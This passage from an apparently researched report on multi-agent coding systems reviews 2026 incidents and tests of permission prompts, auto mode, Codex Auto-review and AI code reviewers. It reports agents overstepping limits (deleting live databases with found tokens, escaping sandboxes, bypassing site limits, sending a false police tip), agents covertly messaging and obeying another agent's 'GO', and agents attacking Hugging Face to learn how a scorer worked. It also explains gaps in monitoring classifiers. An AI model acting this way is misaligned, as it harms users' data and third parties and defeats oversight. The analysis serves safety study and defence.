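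In a simulated chain of agents, five models each wrote answers from another agent's report. When an attacker had deceived that agent, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. They made no errors in 780 trials when they also had the original record.

Wang and Mannby didn't measure how checking affects the number of tasks completed, but it does take extra work. In the Claude Code test with the combined forgery, an orchestrator that read the files itself averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls, compared with 3.2 when it delegated. Another remedy would be to have a strong model read untrusted material, since equally strong subagents almost eliminated the failures, but this gives up the savings from using a cheaper model.

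Checking the original also conflicts with separation, because it exposes the agent with the tools to any instructions in the source. For code, an orchestrator can sometimes avoid this exposure by testing the claim instead of rereading the text. In the package example, a test that tries to use an expired session would show that the note was false.

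## Incidents in deployed systems

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking them. In several incidents in 2026, a coding agent doing ordinary work deleted files or databases that its user needed. In others, agents being tested acted on real systems outside the test. The accounts come from people who lost data and from companies whose products or models did the damage, and both have reasons to shift blame away from themselves.

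### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Most of what outsiders know about the agent's steps comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted about 30 hours later. He describes four steps:

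1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token had been created for adding and removing web domains.
4. It made a single call to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume that held the live database. This took nine seconds.

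Crane wrote that the backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the interface deleted the volume at once. A user who deleted a volume through Railway's website instead had 48 hours to undo it. A Railway employee described the same difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, so a user had already lost data because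 of the missing delay before the PocketOS incident.

The two accounts disagree about tokens and backups. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate off-site backups and has since recovered all the data. Crane's post predates that recovery, so it doesn't contradict it. The lasting harm therefore seems to have been the disruption rather than the loss of three months of records.

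Crane relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is poor evidence of the cause. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes new text based on the conversation, and a question that implies a fault makes an admission more likely. One of the two rules the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands, but deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command. The reasoning recorded before the call would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

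A token limited to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and a delay like the one on Railway's website would have made it easy to reverse. Railway has since added that delay to its API. It's harder to judge whether a permission prompt would have helped, because Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands.

### Links and addresses that led to live data

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*. Ten went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The project's script couldn't refresh the old copy, so the agent wrote a script to clear it out, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

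The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. The junctions pointed to the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, says the script was written not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but a junction is not a symbolic link. TechRadar instead describes a check that protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live ones. It also deleted most of the project's Git data, leaving Git able to list 7,221 file paths but not restore their contents.

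The developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub or a similar service properly. A remote copy would have saved most of his work. The instruction to leave the live files alone did not block writes to them, and an operating-system limit that let the script write only to the test copy would have prevented the loss. All three reports rely on one Reddit post, since deleted, and cite no independent confirmation.

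A user of OpenAI's Codex reported a similar loss on the company's forum, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. He had mapped his Downloads, Documents and other personal folders from one drive to another, and he says Codex wiped about 240 GB after he asked it to move some downloaded source code between those drives. This is also one person's account, but it suggests that confusing folder links cause problems for more than one vendor's agent.

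The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes another case, in which a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database structure of a personal project and gave it access to the live database. On 28 July, the agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. Prisma uses a disposable "shadow" database for this kind of work. The agent gave it the live database's address instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

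*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, which erases live data if the shadow database is set to the live address. Will Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames the tools for such losses, not the agents. He is promoting a new version that has no shadow database or reset command, but he has a point, because the documentation warned against using the live address and the warning did not prevent the losses. He adds that when a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block, and an agent may use it. In one case he cites, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables.

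The July command would also have been hard for a human approver to catch, because it looked like a harmless comparison and the error was in one of the addresses. Credentials that worked only on a test database would have protected the data even if the approver had missed the error.

### A deletion with several models

One deletion involved more than one model instance. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable to write a script to clean up temporary files other agents had left behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Fable started a new copy of itself to review the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to a weaker model, Opus 5, and then to the still weaker Opus 4.8.

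Opus 4.8 tested whether a script would refuse to delete important folders, including Guillemot's home directory. The script correctly identified them as dangerous to delete. But the test's cleanup step reused a variable that still held the path of the home directory, and began deleting its contents. Guillemot lost 700 GB, including a week's work, before he could stop it. He recovered most of it from Git, session logs and other records.

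Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch probably contributed, since Fable 5 is better at coding than Opus 4.8. That is a guess based on the models' general ability, and a single agent could easily make the same mistake with a variable. The case does show that a safety measure can change which model finishes a dangerous task. It would have been safer to stop the task or to run the test in a sandbox that couldn't reach the home directory.

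### Agents that were meant to be isolated

Communication between agents mattered in the largest incident, although no orchestrator had set it up. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Each agent had its own sandbox, no general internet access and no permitted way to contact the others.

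METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files anyway. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an internal service that all the sandboxes used to install software packages. OpenAI had assumed that the sandboxes would keep the agents apart, but METR's understanding is that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving messages. The service also had its own internet access for downloading packages, and agents misused it to get out of their sandboxes.

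Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents already had the string they needed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never checked how they had found the string, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

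The messages also weakened some agents' restraint. One agent paused because the attack was outside its task. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization, although the second had no authority to give it. Prompt injection exploits the same confusion between text and authority. Other agents read the messages and refused to take part. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messaging began because agents generalized from training in which they were allowed to cooperate. If so, training models to work in teams can change how they behave when they are supposed to work alone.

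The agents obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

People had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, agents overloaded the package service and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations without understanding what the messages meant. The alert had worked, so the failure was partly one of human review.

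OpenAI made several changes afterwards:

- It is isolating sandboxes more strictly, so that one compromised service doesn't open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
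- It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved the monitors used in its investigation with lessons from this incident, so detecting the same incident again is weak evidence that they would detect a different one. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users, but it is also OpenAI's own finding.

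METR's account is the more independent of the two, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's statements as evidence of the changes it has made.

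### Claude on live websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of action Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

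Some of these cases began with instructions that didn't fit the website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which the model Haiku 4.5 was asked to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. The model submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page that never came. In another evaluation, its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

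At least one case came from everyday use inside the company. A researcher's agent, running Mythos 5, found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, and used one to query the agency's database without paying the fee. As at PocketOS, the agent used a credential it had found for a purpose the issuer had not intended.

Before publishing these cases, Anthropic had already added a classifier, described in its August *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. In October, the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic can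 establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in the company's tests, but it already knew about those cases.

Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organizations at their request, so outsiders can't easily check what happened. The Philadelphia police are an exception because the department published its own account, which says it found no sign of unauthorized access to its systems.

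### How much delegation had to do with it

These incidents provide little evidence that splitting work among agents causes disasters.

| Incident | Agents involved | Access that made it possible | Role of messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | One | A token for the whole hosting account | None reported |
| 48,218 live files | One | Permission to delete live files | None reported |
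| 22 database tables | One | Credentials for the live database | None reported |
| 700 GB home directory | A main agent and a reviewing copy, with two changes of model | Permission to delete the home directory | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | About 1,200 | A package service shared by all the sandboxes | Central |
| Claude on live websites | One in each case described | Live internet access | None reported |

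In each of the first three cases, one agent with too much access took a single wrong step, and a better brief or report would not have helped. An orchestrated system could suffer the same loss, since every subagent with a shell and a stored credential could take the same step. Messages between agents were central to the Hugging Face incident, but the agents had built their own channel, so the incident is evidence about unintended communication rather than about an orchestrator assigning work as designed.

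Public incident reports are poor evidence of how rarely delegation goes wrong. A missing database is obvious within minutes, and its owner has good reason to complain in public. When an orchestrator leaves a field name out of a brief, the result is usually an ordinary bug that someone fixes or nobody notices. Public accounts also seldom describe how an agent divided its work, so a faulty brief could go unreported even when it contributed to a major loss.

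### The missing denominator

The cases also can't show how often agents destroy data, because vendors don't publish the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose ten deletions became public in a year with 100 million coding sessions. The rate would be one in ten million sessions if every deletion became public, but one in ten thousand if only one in a thousand did.

Incident databases don't show how often coding agents fail. The AI Incident Database relies on public reports, but people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong, and many who lose a few files probably don't report that either. Its entries are also cautiously worded. For example, its page on the *Railway API* says that an agent "reportedly" deleted the PocketOS database.

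The largest published review of runs is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training runs, subagents and other internal work for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found four incidents, about one per 120 million transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others as severe.

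The rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In all four incidents, a setup mistake had connected Claude to the open internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and most of the 481 million runs probably offered no such opportunity. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts, which is more than 2,500 times the rate across all 481 million runs. The number of incidents also depends on how serious an action must be to count, and the four exclude the milder cases that Anthropic described in October. Neither rate covers customers' coding sessions, where agents may hold real credentials for live databases.

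The share of agents that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident can also be roughly estimated. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if there were at least 20,000, the share was at most about 6%. But these agents had reduced safeguards, and many had impossible tasks, so the estimate can't be applied to commercial products.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). It gives the same limit for subagents gaining permissions they shouldn't have, one of the few published figures on a failure specific to delegation. A long session can involve hundreds of completions, though. If each completion had exactly a 0.01% chance of such an event, independent of the others, a session with 300 completions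 would have about a 3% chance of at least one. The true chance per session could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the events may cluster in a few sessions.

Tests designed to provoke destructive behaviour give much higher figures. According to the same summary, when testers had written the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of trials and Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, did so in 40% to 48%. These results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often users lose data. To measure that, a vendor would have to count the sessions in which an agent could change live data and report how many ended in damage.

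## Tests of review by people, classifiers and code checkers

Review can happen before an action runs or before a project accepts finished code. An action reviewer has seconds to decide whether a command should run, and may be unable to undo a mistake. A code reviewer has time to test the patch, but can't tell from it whether the agent, say, emptied a database while writing it. Claude Code relies on both kinds of review, because its automated approval lets agents edit project files freely on the assumption that someone can check the changes later.

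### How carefully people read permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. But Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

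Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.) The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Claude Code's action classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

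| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If a tester had also read every prompt, the share caught would have risen by about half a percentage point.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Still, the decline fits older research, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to browser warnings and security dialogues the more often they see them.

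The experiment probably overstates the gap between people and the classifier. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it targeted a real database. The planted command also replaced an unrelated request, which should help a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either people or the classifier, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 1,053. The finding that people miss most of these commands is much more reliable than the exact ratio.

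Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the auto mode figure would be lower even if auto mode did not reduce harm.

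Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Respondents who worried more about the risks didn't consistently pay closer attention either. For six of the seven types of action, developers in safety-critical fields reported approving without close review more often than others did. These results are self-reported, but few respondents have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

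### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By late November it was the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular actions. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because nearly anything could run under them.
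2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, apart from certain protected files. The first time Claude's file tools try to read outside that directory, the user gets a prompt.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
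5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so Claude carries on without the blocked action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the classifier, which had two stages at the time. The first was a fast filter that gave only a yes-or-no answer and erred towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model processed the same material again and wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

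The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple reads and searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text in a file the agent reads can't reach it directly. Anthropic found that adding this material also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without it, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. For commands that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether the project has any and gives the classifier the result.

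Several of the blocked categories match incidents from 2026. One is searching for credentials that the user never offered, as the PocketOS agent did. Another is deleting everything under a path held in a variable when the conversation doesn't show the variable's value, which closely matches the command that began erasing Guillemot's home directory. Auto mode might not have prevented either loss, because a command inside a longer script may be harder to recognize.

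### What happens when the agent delegates

If a classifier judges a subagent's actions by what the user asked for, anything the orchestrator requests looks authorized, because the orchestrator's brief takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the brief before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the brief with the user's actual request. The classifier then reviews the subagent's actions by the same steps it uses for the orchestrator's.

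When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report. This check can't block the report, so if something looks wrong, Claude Code delivers it with a security warning. Such warnings are useful but not reliable. In Wang and Mannby's forgery test, the orchestrator sometimes accepted a false claim despite a warning.

The checks are also designed to catch dangerous actions, so a mistaken diagnosis can pass all of them. For example, the false note in a package's documentation led the login agents to delete a session check. The brief describes an ordinary code change, and the classifier does not check edits inside the working directory, so only a test or a code reviewer could catch the deletion.

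### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic reported results for auto mode on three sets of actions. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized while trying to help, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

The 17% is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

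In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. A user who writes "Clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic says it tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

A low false alarm rate can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false alarms. Each does little harm, since Claude usually finds another way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at Gusto, a software company, for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents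 as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions of only 26 reviewed actions would produce that many denials even if no action were dangerous.

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. One of the Gusto engineers switches out of auto mode to verify each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

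### A test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with a clear purpose but a vague scope. They wrote 128 prompts about four chores: deleting old Git branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In one, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also lists similar jobs the agent must leave alone. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, a fixed list defined which items the agent was allowed to act on.

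Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. An action counted as unsafe if it affected any item outside the list.

| Actions | Unsafe actions that auto mode allowed | Safe actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

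The agent edited the files because it often couldn't find the usual command. To cancel a job, it opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the entry. The file was in the project folder, so auto mode approved the edit without review. The agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade anything.

Auto mode had a small overall effect on these tasks. Claude safely completed 38 of the 128 with no permission checks and 42 in auto mode.

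The tests have several limitations, but these don't bring auto mode's miss rate close to 17%. One of the four chores, removing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. The tools were simulated, and a real company's job list would seldom be an editable file in the project folder. Another Claude model judged which actions were unsafe, though a human annotator agreed with it on 44 of 50.

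### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, April | 142 | 81% |
| Planted dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% |

Much of the spread comes from how researchers chose the cases. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they were dangerous enough for a person to notice. The August commands were obviously dangerous. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones, where a classifier that can't read tool results has little information to tell them apart.

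The studies also define danger differently. Ji and colleagues consider cancelling someone else's unimportant job as unsafe as cancelling a critical one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a softer standard, the scope a reasonable user would think they had authorized, and grades the consequences separately. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped when their prompts spelled out what the user had authorized, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement from the same tasks.

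Gaps in coverage explain only part of the classifier's miss rate in Ji and colleagues' test. Excluding the file edits it never reviewed lowers the rate from 81% to 70%.

The hard part of review seems to be working out what the user meant. When models judged requests against explicit authorization policies in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrongly approved only 1 of 436 forbidden requests and wrongly refused 10 of 745 permitted ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved 258 of the forbidden requests, so clear rules help only if the reviewer can apply them.

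When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous. Its August announcement doesn't discuss Ji and colleagues' test, and its November documentation still exempts most edits in the working directory. In March, Anthropic justified this exemption by saying that version control makes such edits reviewable. That works for source code, but not for a file that controls a running system, because the edit may take effect before anyone reviews it. Users can lower the risk by forbidding edits to such files and naming the exact items to delete or cancel.

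### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

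Auto-review's reviewer receives more material than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. This should make it better at telling where a job number came from, but it is also more exposed to hostile text in the tool results. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

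Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests. They don't give the number of test cases. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate looks better than Anthropic's 17%, but it comes from invented examples, and nobody has published a test of both systems on the same overeager actions. Auto-review also has a gap like auto mode's, because it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox. If the sandbox lets the agent write to a folder, the agent can delete everything in it without review.

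### Deliberate attacks on both systems

For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review was 5.83%.

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Claude ran with no permission checks, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. The Codex results are better evidence of how much review helps. Without any restrictions, 137 attempts (19.03%) succeeded against Sol, and Auto-review cut that to 42. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

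In a two-week trial with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic used one set of successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI agent security, welcomed the injection results but asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode in August and that Anthropic described the classifier as a best effort, not a guarantee.

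### Reviewing what a command does

Some harmful commands, such as the database comparison that erased 22 tables in July, look harmless to both people and classifiers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer a short report of what changed.

The paper describes two commands that auto mode allowed. In one, the user had asked Claude to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. The user had requested exactly these commands, and their text didn't show the side effects, but the trial run did. The reviewer blocked both, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

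A trial run in a sandbox can't show what a command would do to systems the sandbox can't reach, such as deleting a volume at an outside hosting company.

### Tests and automated checks of code

A test suite is the most common check on finished code, but a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared results on the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, with results on a stricter set called SWE-ABS. Of 14,446 patches from 39 agents, 2,682 (18.6%) passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Some of those patches may be fine, since the stricter tests can require details that the bug report never mentions.

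Other automated checks look for known patterns, such as an exposed password or a missing file. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a security scanner that found all 17 flaws planted in eight small artificial projects, with two false alarms. The scanner's developers also designed the flaws, so the result is weak evidence that it would find flaws they hadn't thought of.

Checks in daily use can be much less informative. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) compared 175 broken builds with 175 acceptable ones. One check raised an alarm for 174 of the broken builds and all 175 of the acceptable ones, so its alarms were useless for telling them apart. The best check caught about one broken build in four. If one build in ten were broken, even that check would raise false alarms on 4.3% of all builds and true alarms on only 2.7%. A team that blocked every build with an alarm would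 soon ignore the alarms, much as people ignore permission prompts.

### AI reviewers

Shen and colleagues also tested how well AI reviewers catch faulty patches that pass ordinary tests. Three Claude models each reviewed 90 patches to Django, the web framework, written by various coding agents. After the researchers corrected some labels, 55 patches were labelled wrong and 35 correct. The reviewer ran in Claude Code with a fresh context, the bug report and the changed code. It could run commands and write its own tests, so it is a good stand-in for a verifier subagent. Each model worked at several effort settings, which control how much it does before answering.

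| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped, but even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, keeping only the patches that Opus accepts at high effort raises the share of correct ones from 83% to 91%. That improvement may well be worth 12 cents, but it isn't enough to justify merging code without other checks.

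The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the patch got wrong, so a reviewer may have been right to accept the patch. But a model judged what the bug reports require, and no person has repeated that judgment.

An orchestrator's verifier could also do worse than the reviewers in this test, because it may receive only the orchestrator's brief, while the reviewers all received the original bug report. If the brief in the login task states that the function compares local time with UTC, the verifier may check that the patch fixes the comparison without checking whether the comparison caused the bug.

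OpenAI has published figures on a reviewer in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

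*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where *P* is a probability and *C* is a cost or saving. Suppose a real bug costs an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with an even chance of being right is then worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At a one in four chance, it loses 10.

The 52.7% measures how often code authors acted on comments, not how many bugs the reviewer found. Authors may accept a pointless suggestion because that is easier than arguing. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether a review comment was correct.

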